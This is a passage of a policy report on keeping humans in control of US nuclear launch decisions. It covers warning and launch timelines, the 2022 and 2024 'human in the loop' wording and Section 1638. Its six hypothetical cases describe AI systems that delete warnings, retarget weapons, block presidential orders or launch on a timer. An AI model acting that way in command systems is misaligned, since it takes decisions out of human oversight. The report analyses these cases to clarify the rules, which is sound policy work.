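# Human Control over Nuclear Weapons Decisions in US Policy and the 2024 Biden–Xi Statement

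## How a US nuclear order is given and where software already takes part

In the autumn of 2024 the United States made two commitments about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, issued on 24 October, bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. On 16 November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) quotes the Chinese account of the meeting, according to which both leaders emphasized the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

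Both commitments concern nuclear employment, which means using nuclear weapons in war, from the order to its execution, and excludes building or storing them. In June 2026 Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum under which Biden's officials had issued the framework. What such commitments cover depends on what people and machines do between the first warning and a launch. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the official term for the people, procedures, sensors and networks that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034. Much of the detail is secret. Public accounts come from a Pentagon handbook, former officials and a few outside analysts,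 and they disagree on some points.

### Warning, and the conference with the President

If another country fires long-range missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the satellite data and send it to three command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which directs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles started (Knight-Boyle, 2025). *All the King's Weapons*, by Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, draws on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official.

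*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, divides the assessment of an attack into four steps. Surveillance collects the sensor reports. Correlation combines them with each other and with intelligence. At the warning step, staff read automated displays and then hold a voice conference with the sensor sites to confirm that the displays are right. In the final step, assessment, the commander of NORAD uses the sensor data to judge how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress. The Pentagon wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to detect the same event, an approach known as "dual phenomenology".

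If confidence is high enough, the President joins an emergency conference by secure line. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that duty officers bring in steadily more senior people and reach the President last, but would call him straight away in a massive surprise attack. The STRATCOM commander briefs the President on the threat and the possible responses. Other advisers may not get on the line in time. Once the President wants to discuss strikes, the Pentagon command center opens a separate, formal "nuclear decision conference".

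Planners prepare strike options in advance and put them in a "black book", which a military aide carries near the President in a briefcase called the "football". Jimmy Carter complained that the original version was too dense to use quickly, so planners simplified it, and a later aide compared the result to a Denny's breakfast menu. The President may also choose none of the options and wait, or ask STRATCOM for a new plan. Planners can build a small strike fairly fast, but a strike with hundreds of weapons on new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers at STRATCOM and the Pentagon review even improvised plans. Kehler said that STRATCOM had worked for decades to shorten this process.

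According to the Congressional Research Service, the President has sole authority to order a nuclear launch because of his constitutional role as Commander in Chief. He does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, and neither can overrule him. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the research service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

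Presidents have not always kept this authority to themselves. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers, and instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders answer a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Between 1957 and 1968, standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, until Lyndon Johnson's advisers persuaded him to change them. The last formal delegation that Knight-Boyle traces, to the commander of NORAD, ended in 1992. People would have carried out every step of Furtherance, but nobody would have decided at the time whether to strike China, which shows that humans can lose control of the decision even when no computer is involved.

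### Authentication, the order and the launch

To give the order, the President reads a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code only proves who he is and, contrary to a common belief, does not unlock any weapon. Sources disagree about what the football contains. Knight-Boyle writes that it holds secure communications equipment, while the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes it as a case of war plans and options with no communications gear.

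The Pentagon command center then turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the crews know the order is genuine, but not whether the reasons for it were good.

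Several safeguards aim to stop a launch that the President has not ordered. The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present, with some exceptions, during any operation with a nuclear weapon. A permissive action link is a coded lock in the warhead that keeps it from arming without the right code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) treats such devices as one part of "use control", along with procedures and physical security. Submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders still had the technical means to fire until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to the submarines' missiles.

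On land, two-officer crews launch the missiles. Five crews share a squadron of 50 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and both officers in a crew must turn their keys together to cast the crew's "vote". Two votes launch the missiles, so, as Knight-Boyle points out, six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead. This arrangement keeps one rogue crew from launching and a few reluctant crews from blocking a launch, so it helps ensure that the order is carried out at least as much as it serves as a check on it. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain.

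No one can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight. An order to cancel could in principle still arrive before launch, but there is little time for it when the crews are two minutes from firing. Bombers need hours to reach their release points and can turn back on the way. The Department of Defense says NC3 must make possible both the employment and the "termination" of nuclear operations, so an order to stop must also get through, perhaps over networks already damaged by attack.

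### How many minutes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned against fast launch, assumed a Russian missile attack and a US response by launch under attack, the option to fire the land-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before the enemy's warheads land. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Lewis's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* give figures for some of the same steps.

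| Step | Minutes after the Russian launch (Blair) | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | |
| President and advisers join the conference | 4 to 9 | |
| STRATCOM briefs threat and options | 9 to 10 | |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10 to 15 | about 10 (Knight-Boyle) |
| President deliberates | 10 to 17 | under 10 minutes in all (Congressional Research Service); 2 to 3 at best (NTI) |
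| President gives the order and authenticates | 17 to 17.5 | |
| Pentagon sends the order | 18 to 20 | one minute (Knight-Boyle) |
| Crews check the order and prepare | 20 to 22 | |
| ICBMs leave their silos | 22 to 27 | within 2 minutes of the order (Lewis) |
| Russian warheads begin to land | 27 to 30 | about 30 (Congressional Research Service) |
| Submarine missiles launch | from 35 to 40 | 12 minutes (Lewis) or 15 (Knight-Boyle) after the order |

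The flight time is the most certain number in the table because physics determines it, and the time left for the President is the least certain. Analysts calculate the President's time by subtracting the other steps from the flight time, so any uncertainty about those steps carries over to it. This is probably why published figures range from two minutes to nearly ten. The table also covers only one scenario, in which the equipment works and people can be reached. Missiles from submarines near the US coast could arrive in half the time, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Blair (2007) put the shortest time at 12 minutes. On Blair's later timeline, the President would still be deliberating when those warheads hit.

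The STRATCOM commander briefs the President on strike options at minute nine or ten, and radars confirm the attack between minutes ten and fifteen. The President therefore begins to choose with only satellite evidence. Independent radar evidence comes while he is deliberating, and he may decide before it arrives if he hurries.

The President does not have to launch quickly. Launch under attack is an option, and most of the submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could fire later. Critics have told Congressional Research Service analysts, or written elsewhere, that the option raises the risk of war by mistake, and that a President without it would have to wait for better information. Its defenders answer that he can already wait, that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack in today's conditions, and that having both a fast and a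 slow response strengthens deterrence. The main question is whether a President and an adviser under time pressure would really feel able to wait. The President could also start the conversation about nuclear use himself, with no deadline. The command center would then follow much the same steps, but there would be time to argue.

### Where software already works

Software takes part at almost every step. It processes the satellite data, drives the warning displays and predicts where the missiles will land. According to Blair, computers update those predictions as the radar data arrive. In peacetime, US missiles are aimed at the open ocean. To carry out a launch order, crews type the number of a strike plan into launch computers, which assign the missiles their targets.

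Less visibly, computation shapes the options in the black book long before a crisis. Engineers model how a target would respond to a nuclear blast, and planners then estimate their chance of success with a short chain of multiplications that the Department of Defense publishes:

probability of arrival = weapon reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defenses

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

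With invented values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 for the three factors in the first line and 0.8 for damage, the expectancy is about 0.65. A planner who wanted a higher expectancy would assign a second weapon. The "option three" that a President reads depends on many such numbers, and he has no time to look at any of them.

Almost all of this automation is rule-based. A programmer writes explicit instructions, and an engineer can in principle trace how an input leads to an output. A later Department of Defense safety manual requires certification of software, hardware and personnel before they take part in nuclear operations. Blair thought that even the human parts had come to resemble a program. He called much of the decision process "quasi-automatic" and described it as going to war by checklist.

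Conventional software and hardware have already produced false warnings of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites directly, learned that the sensors showed no attack, and called off the alert, but by then interceptor aircraft had taken off.

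On 3 June 1980 a failed computer chip sent false missile counts to the displays at Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor. The numbers kept changing and did not match NORAD's. Bomber crews started their engines while duty officers conferred by telephone and concluded that the warning was wrong.

The Soviet case depends more on one man's later recollections. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

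### Machine learning, language models and what STRATCOM has said

The article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data in the 1979 case would almost certainly have declared the attack real, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack, so someone had to look outside that data. That is right but incomplete, because the officers caught the error by checking with the sensor sites, whose own readings the tape had not affected. A program with a separate line to those sites could have found the same contradiction, and a person with only the screen would have made the same mistake as the AI. The officers avoided it because they had a second source of information and thought to check it.

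Machine learning differs from the older software in that nobody writes its rules. During training, the system adjusts a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture patterns in example data, and it then applies them to new inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that people generally cannot turn these parameters back into rules they understand, and that the system can find statistical associations without being able to explain them. For early warning, there is also no data from a real nuclear attack to train on.

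A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on a vast body of text to generate text. Unlike a radar classifier, it could summarize intelligence or draft a list of options. It can also produce fluent but false statements, which engineers call confabulation. A promise about "AI" in nuclear command covers both a classifier that labels a heat signature and a model that writes a briefing, though the two would fail in different ways.

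It is hard to establish how much of this is in use. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that "simpler forms of AI" already work in early-warning sensors and other parts of NC3, but it names no system. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command and control. The only use that the article treats as nearly certain is autocomplete in word processors. It lists others as plausible: predicting which parts will fail, planning the flight path of a cruise missile, fusing data from regional sensors, and offering commanders courses of action. A fair reading is that rule-based automation is used throughout the chain, that some machine learning is probably used near the sensors, and that there is no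 good public evidence of a language model being used between warning and launch.

STRATCOM has said openly that it wants software to do more. At a conference in 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that it was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernizing NC3, and he called for research into the cascading risks that AI might bring into nuclear decisions. In 2025 he told Congress that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would "maintain a human 'in the loop'" (testimony linked in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 2025).

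Admiral Richard Correll took over Stratcom in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* (2026) reports his prediction that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would gain "a profound, possibly existential advantage". He considered it settled that AI would be present in future conflict, but thought it was still an open question how to integrate it in a way that "preserves human judgment and reduces the risks of miscalculation". His list did not separate nuclear from conventional command.

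Blair's timeline suggests limits on how much software could "accelerate" the process, to use Cotton's word. He estimates that the warning teams need about three minutes to get from the first satellite data to a stated level of confidence, and that the next five minutes go largely on getting the President and his advisers onto a call. Better software might shorten the warning assessment but would do little to speed up the call. The only other large block of time before the order goes out is the President's own deliberation.

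## What "a human in the loop" means in the 2022 review and the 2024 framework

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) addresses the human in the loop in one sentence, on its thirteenth page. The department published the review with the National Defense Strategy on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, also titled *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Two years later, Biden's officials put nearly the same words into the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, as the last item on a list of prohibited uses of AI. The table below splits both texts at the same points, and each column gives the full wording when read downward.

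| | 2022 review | 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do what | "In all cases, the United States will maintain" | "covered agencies are prohibited from using AI with the intent or purpose to: Remove" |
| The person | "a human 'in the loop'" | "a human 'in the loop'" |
| The steps | "for all actions critical to informing and executing" | "for actions critical to informing and executing" |
| The decisions | "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate" | "decisions by the President to initiate or terminate" |
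| The subject | "nuclear weapon employment" | "nuclear weapons employment" |

The 2022 sentence closes a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized launches. In that paragraph, the department describes its safeguards, including several layers of control over the missiles on daily alert and redundant sensors. It adds that the United States can launch under attack but does not depend on doing so. The paragraph does not mention AI, so the promise covers any technology that might take a person's place, including a relay or a clock.

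The 2024 framework replaces the 2022 review's promise to keep a human in the loop with a ban that applies only when certain agencies use AI with the intent of removing that human. It also omits the review's words "in all cases" and "all". The omission probably changes little, since a ban on removing a human for "actions critical to" a decision most naturally covers any such action.

The change from "and" to "or" seems to be a correction. A very literal reader could take the 2022 sentence to protect only decisions that both start and stop nuclear use, which no order does. Nobody seems to read it that way, but "or" rules the reading out. The Trump administration also wrote "initiate or terminate" in its May 2026 report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes. That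 report drops "actions critical to" and promises a human in the loop for informing and executing the President's decisions. Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024) presents the 2024 clause as a restatement of Biden's existing position. That is fair for the change to "or", but it leaves out the narrowing to AI.

Between the two texts, US officials tried to get other countries to adopt similar wording. In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper to "maintain human control and involvement" for the same kinds of critical action. The United States then put the phrase into the February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI. Su and colleagues report that officials removed it before the launch that November, after talks with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The 2024 framework directed military users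 of AI to follow the declaration and added the nuclear rule that the declaration lacked.

### In the loop, on the loop, or only in the room

Neither the review nor the framework defines "in the loop". The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Department of Defense definition for weapons in general, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize the attack. A human "on the loop" supervises and can stop an automated action, but the system does not wait for approval before choosing or attacking a target. In a fully automated system, no human has either role. The association adds that there are no agreed definitions of how large a role AI may have in nuclear operations.

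One way to tell these arrangements apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. The process stops if the person is in the loop but continues if they are on the loop. If the person is merely present, the outcome is the same whether or not they act.

US missile crews are in the loop by this test, because the missiles stay in their silos unless enough officers turn their keys. If engineers replaced the keys with an automatic launch and gave the officers a cancel button, the officers would be on the loop. Without the button, they would be present but unable to stop the launch. Even with the button, they would need enough time to decide whether to press it. Warning teams need about three minutes to assess the first data, so if the countdown were shorter than that, an officer would have no good grounds for the decision.

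The 2012 definition works well enough for carrying out an attack but badly for informing the President, because a person reading a radar display isn't selecting a target. For warning and advice, the nearest equivalent is that a person must pass on each report before it reaches the next level. The present voice check with the sensor sites works this way.

An officer who forwards whatever appears on the screen is in the loop, because nothing moves without him, even if he exercises no judgment. "Human control" suggests something more. *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the 2022 sentence as a commitment to always keep human control over nuclear weapons. That overstates the sentence, which requires a person at the steps that inform or carry out a President's decision but doesn't require that person to control the outcome.

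### The clause term by term

The other words of the 2024 clause can be read tightly or loosely too, and in most cases both readings are fair.

On the narrowest reading of "remove", an agency removes a human only when it takes the last person out of a step where someone now works. The widest reading also covers steps that never had a person, and steps where the person stays but can no longer affect the result. Ordinary usage favors a narrow reading, because a person has to be present to be removed. That makes today's arrangements the baseline, but they are largely secret and already rely heavily on software, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a removal. Engineers could also design a new network with no person at a given step, and this would not count as removing anyone.

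The phrase "a human" also doesn't specify how many people must take part. If software cast one of the two crew votes needed to launch a squadron's missiles, a human would still be in the loop on the narrow reading, but the protection against a single rogue crew would be gone.

"Human in the loop" could require as little as one person acting at some point between the first warning and the launch, or as much as a person acting at every critical step with enough information, time and authority to refuse. The clause's wording supports a reading between these. It requires a human for "actions", in the plural, so one human somewhere in the chain is not enough, but it doesn't mention information or time.

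The framework does not define "critical". Read narrowly, "actions critical to" could cover only actions without which the President could not decide or the forces could not carry out his decision. This reading has the odd result that neither assessment is critical, because radar backs up the satellites, and that fewer steps count as critical as the backups improve. Read widely, the phrase could cover any action whose failure might change the outcome. Both assessments would then be critical, since an error in either could lead a President to the wrong choice. The wide reading fits the paragraph in the 2022 review, where the department's concern was mistaken launches.

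"Informing" covers at least what advisers tell the President during the emergency conference, namely the assessment of the attack and the briefing on options. In its broadest sense, it also covers everything that shapes those briefings, including blast damage models that engineers built years earlier. The word "critical" must exclude some of this work, or the requirement for a human in the loop would apply to every planning spreadsheet.

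The word "informing" adds to the clause only if it requires someone other than the President in the process that produces his information. The President hears the advice and decides, so if he counted as the human in the loop, the requirement for "informing" would always be met.

The narrowest reading of "executing" is the launch itself, when the crews turn their keys. The widest covers everything after the President gives the order, from authentication and the writing and sending of the message to unlocking, launch and flight. Including flight would go too far for missiles, which have no crew. But bomber crews carry out the order for hours and can still turn back, so an AI pilot on a nuclear bomber would remove people from a long and important part of the execution.

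Read narrowly, "decisions by the President" covers only his own choice to start or stop nuclear use. It excludes a commander's choice to raise the alert level or send bombers into the air, even though an opponent might take those moves as preparation for an attack. It also excludes a launch by a commander to whom the President had delegated authority, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s. A wider reading treats delegated and standing orders as the President's decisions too, because the authority comes from him. The 2022 joint paper refers to "sovereign decisions", which suits three countries with different systems and does not tie the promise to one person.

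"Terminate" means at least ending nuclear use after it has begun. Read more broadly, it also covers cancelling a launch that crews have not yet carried out, or recalling bombers. The word applies the rule to stopping as well as starting. A designer worried about accidents might not choose that, because many people would want a program to cancel a strike if it could do so faster than any officer. On the broader reading, the clause forbids using AI to remove people from relaying the President's order to stop. It probably does not forbid a safety device that halts a launch on its own, because such a device is not carrying out a decision by the President.

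### Whom and what the ban covered

The clause was part of a longer set of rules, some of which narrowed it. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) ordered officials to write the framework and defined the "covered agencies" as the intelligence agencies and any other federal agency that used AI as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes military command and control. The definition plainly covered the Department of Defense but left out the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The ban would not have applied if a member of that staff had used a language model to write the President a note on his options.

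The ban covered only the functions of a system that used or relied on AI. The words "rely on" extended it to ordinary software that acted on an AI model's classification of an incoming signal without human approval. The framework largely excluded basic research and controlled testing, so a laboratory exercise in which a model took the role of the warning officer would probably have been allowed.

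It is harder to say what counted as AI. NSM-25 took its definitions from Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 general order on AI, which defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. On its own, that definition could include much conventional software. But Biden also told officials to keep the framework as consistent as possible with M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget's rules for AI outside national security systems, which exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. The better reading is therefore that the ban did not cover the rule-based automation that makes up most of the nuclear chain.

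Under the phrase "with the intent or purpose to", an official who installs a program to save time can say that removing an officer was never the purpose. "Intent" may be broader, since lawyers often treat a result as intended if the person knew it would follow. An engineer who knows that officers will no longer see certain alarms would meet that test, but a faulty update that bypassed an officer by accident would not. The framework's general instruction not to use AI "in a manner or for purposes that pose unacceptable levels of risk" could cover the accident once someone noticed it, but the framework does not specify which risks are unacceptable.

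Nobody in an agency could waive the nuclear ban. Each agency's Chief AI Officer, the official in charge of its AI policy, could waive one or more of the framework's "minimum risk management practices" for a particular AI application for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would, for example, unacceptably impede critical operations, and had to tell the head of the department and the President's national security adviser within three days. But the officer could waive only those practices, which applied to uses that the framework classed as "high-impact" or as affecting federal personnel. Liang also concluded that waivers would not be available for prohibited uses. Department heads could add to the list of prohibitions, but the framework gave them no power to shorten it. Only the Deputies Committee of the National Security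 Council, where the second-ranking officials of the security departments meet, could revise the framework.

The waivable rules still mattered for nuclear systems because they applied to AI that the ban allowed. An AI program that helped to assess an attack would almost certainly count as high-impact, since its output could be a principal basis for a decision with grave risks to national security. The agency would then have to test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A Chief AI Officer could waive all of these requirements, including the training that would help operators question the program's output, but could not waive the requirement to keep a human in the loop.

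Instead of seeking a waiver, an agency could more easily avoid the ban by concluding that a step was not "critical" or that its software did not "remove" anyone. The framework told agencies to review each use of AI to see whether it was high-impact, but it set out no such review for prohibited uses and assigned no outside body to settle disputes. Liang reports that Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticized the whole policy for lacking "transparency, independent oversight", and ways for individuals to obtain accountability. Toomey was not talking about nuclear weapons, but his criticism applies at least as well to the nuclear clause, because the systems it covers are among the most secret the government has.

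### Six cases

The table applies both texts to six hypothetical systems. The verdicts are interpretations of the wording, since no US official has publicly ruled on such cases.

| System | 2024 clause | What decides it | 2022 sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier discards warnings before an officer sees them | Undecided | "remove" | Undecided |
| A language model drafts the President's options | Allowed if a person must approve the draft | "in the loop" | Allowed on the same condition |
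| Software relays an authenticated order automatically | Allowed, unless the relay uses AI | "AI" | Undecided |
| Software changes targets automatically | Undecided | "decisions by the President" | Undecided |
| A system blocks an order | Allowed if the officers stay | "in the loop" | Allowed on the same condition |
| A timer launches if no one answers | Allowed if it is a simple timer, barred if it relies on AI | "AI" | Barred |

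The classifier might be a machine-learning program that sorts infrared signals from the warning satellites and deletes those it attributes to sunlight on clouds, the cause of the false alarm that Petrov faced in 1983. If officers now look at such signals, the program would remove the officers from a step in informing the President. It would easily meet the intent test, because its whole purpose is to spare officers from seeing false alarms. But software already processes the satellite data before anyone sees a display. If that software already deletes the same signals, the new program would only replace other software and would not remove anyone.

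The public does not know which of these is true. The stakes are the same either way, because an officer cannot question a warning he never receives. Radar might still pick up the missiles later, but by then the President would have lost much of his time to think. A classifier that labeled doubtful signals and left them on the screen would be consistent with the clause.

The clause is fairly easy to apply to language models. A model that only wrote a first draft would satisfy it, because the draft would still pass through the planners, the lawyers and the STRATCOM commander before anything reached the President. The clause would bar a model from sending its draft straight to the President, on the argument above that he cannot be the human in the loop for the information he receives.

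It remains unclear how much review is enough. A planner with a week can rework a draft, but a commander who receives a new option during a ten-minute crisis may only have time to read it aloud, and he would still be in the loop. Two other prohibitions in the framework help a little. One barred AI estimates of civilian casualties before an attack unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw the estimates. This would apply to the casualty figures attached to a strike option. The other barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader, a weaker requirement than the nuclear clause, under which a person had to be involved.

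An automatic relay would do the work of the Pentagon command center. Ordinary software could check the President's code, write the message and transmit it. The 2024 ban would not apply to that software, because it is not AI on the better reading of the definition. A relay that used machine learning to recognize the President's voice and identify the option he wanted would be AI, and it would remove the staff from a step required to send any order. It could also get the option's number wrong.

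The 2022 sentence is not limited to AI, so whether it covers this case depends on whether sending the message is a critical action that needs its own human or just a connection between humans, the President and the launch crew. Either way, a relay that runs without people removes one point at which an officer could question an order.

Retargeting raises the question of how specific a President's decision is. Suppose he chooses an option that includes an enemy's mobile missile launchers, and an AI program then moves the aim points because the launchers have driven away. If he decided on a plan, the aim points are details, and launch computers already assign targets. If he decided on particular targets, a person has to approve each change, as the 2012 definition would also require. The second view is safer, since a new aim point might be next to a city and would not have been seen by the lawyers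 who reviewed the plan.

One sentence in the 2024 framework places AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under a separate Pentagon directive, 3000.09. The sentence is in the section on high-impact uses, so it probably doesn't affect the prohibitions, but an agency could argue that it exempts targeting software from the entire framework.

The coded locks in US warheads already block unauthorized use, and they are not generally seen as removing a human from the loop. An AI system might similarly compare an authenticated launch order with the warning data and block the order if it found no sign of an attack. A launch would still require every officer it requires now. Their actions would no longer be enough to cause a launch, but they would still be necessary, which is all that "in the loop" ordinarily means. If the system replaced the officers who authenticate the order, the 2024 framework's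 ban on removing a human would apply.

There is a good argument against allowing even the milder version. Officials wrote the framework partly to keep the use of AI consistent with the President's authority to decide on military operations, and a program that can overrule him is hard to reconcile with that authority. The filter could also block an order to stop, letting a strike continue against the President's wishes. On a broad reading of "in the loop", which includes the power to make something happen as well as the power to prevent it, the clause bars the filter.

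The timer is a machine that launches unless someone cancels it within a set time, so the people around it are on the loop at best. The 2022 sentence bars it because the launch goes ahead when no human acts. The President's switching it on beforehand, much as Presidents once approved the Furtherance orders in advance, would not be enough, because the sentence requires a human for executing the decision as well as for making it. The sentence is also fairly read as barring a timer that no President switched on. A very literal reader could say that it does not apply there because there was no presidential decision to execute, but such a launch would be unauthorized, and the paragraph containing the sentence is about unauthorized launches.

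The 2024 ban does not clearly cover this machine, because a clock that counts down and sends a signal follows a rule that a person wrote and, on the better reading of the definition, is not AI. The ban would apply if a machine-learning program started the clock because it had detected an attack or inferred from the silence that the President was dead, since the launch would then rely on AI.

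## Which US commitments bind, and what remains after the 2026 repeal

Of the two American texts on keeping a human in the loop, only the 2024 framework contained an order to agencies. It probably lost its force on 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded the memorandum it was based on. No statute seems to have replaced it. Senators were drafting bans on AI in nuclear launch in spring 2026, which suggests that the law did not already contain one. The remaining commitments are a one-sentence statement of policy in a 2024 law, a promise that the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, and older Pentagon safety rules that a Secretary of Defense can rewrite.

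The table ranks the kinds of commitment by what happens to an official who ignores them.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Whom it binds | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in statute | None in force, it seems; the Senate's fiscal 2027 draft would be one | The officials, or the spending, that the law names | Congress, over a veto if necessary | The act is illegal, and spending against a funding bar can be a crime |
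| Presidential framework | The 2024 framework, probably rescinded | The agencies it covers | The President, at any time | Discipline inside the government |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09; the nuclear surety rules | The department's military and civilian staff | The Secretary of Defense | Discipline, or loss of certification for nuclear work |
| Statement of policy in statute | Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act | No one in particular | Congress | Awkward hearings, perhaps a smaller budget |
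| Posture review | The 2022 review | The department's planners, loosely | Any later administration | Criticism |

The framework ranks above the directive because a President outranks a Secretary, but the directive may matter more in daily work because units base their procedures on it. Section 1638 is the hardest to rank. It is more durable than any presidential order because only Congress can remove it, but an official can ignore it without committing an offence.

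Presidential orders of this kind also give outsiders no grounds to sue. Trump's June memorandum ends with the usual disclaimer of any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. If an agency had broken the framework's nuclear ban, only its superiors could have acted, and they would probably have done so in secret.

### Section 1638

Congress came closest to a rule of its own in the fiscal year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Biden signed it in December 2024, two months after his officials issued the framework. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* has two parts. Subsection (a) records an opinion, called a "sense of Congress". Subsection (b) states that, as US policy, "the use of artificial intelligence efforts should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards".

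Subsection (b) lists the ways AI might do this. AI might affect how weapons systems function or how forces validate messages from command authorities. It might also weaken "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when people carry out the President's decisions about nuclear employment.

The phrase "should not compromise" allows AI in any of these areas as long as it doesn't weaken the safeguard. A machine-learning tool that caught forged launch messages better than officers do would meet this standard, even if it took over the officers' job. It would probably have failed the framework's test, which was whether a human had been removed from the loop. Congress didn't define "integrity" or name anyone to judge whether a safeguard had been weakened.

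A "positive" action is one that somebody takes, so a system that launches unless someone cancels would violate the principle. But the section applies only to AI, so it probably would not cover a simple clock, which fell outside the framework for the same reason.

The words "in execution" also narrow Section 1638. It calls for human action only in executing decisions, while the 2022 review and the framework also cover informing them. Congress mostly encouraged the use of AI to inform decisions. In subsection (a), it welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons behave, but called for "particular care" that the new tools don't put strategic assets at greater risk. A classifier that deleted doubtful warnings before an officer saw them would raise a question of care under subsection (a), and arguably no other.

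Section 1638 creates no offence because it addresses no official, sets no penalty and contains neither "shall" nor "may not". It creates no funding bar either, since it does not mention money. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that comparable language in a disability law expressed what Congress preferred and gave patients no rights that a court could enforce. The summary of Section 1638 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, overstates the provision by describing it as something that "requires" AI not to compromise safeguards.

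Congress can impose binding requirements on the nuclear forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, every defense act since fiscal 2017 has prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs. The fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, moved that minimum into Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent law governing the military, so Congress no longer has to renew it each year. Congress could have written a human-in-the-loop requirement into law the same way.

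The federation's overview of the fiscal 2026 act covers missiles, bombers and a new program for developing warheads quickly, but mentions no provision on AI in nuclear command. The overview includes only selected notable items, so it could have omitted a minor clause, but it would probably have included a ban on AI in nuclear launch.

Section 1638 still has some value. A President cannot rescind a statute by memorandum, and Trump's memorandum directs agencies to implement it "consistent with applicable law", so the June 2026 repeal left the section unchanged. If a general proposes an automatic launch system, a senator can cite the section and ask how the proposal is consistent with it.

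### What the June 2026 memorandum repealed

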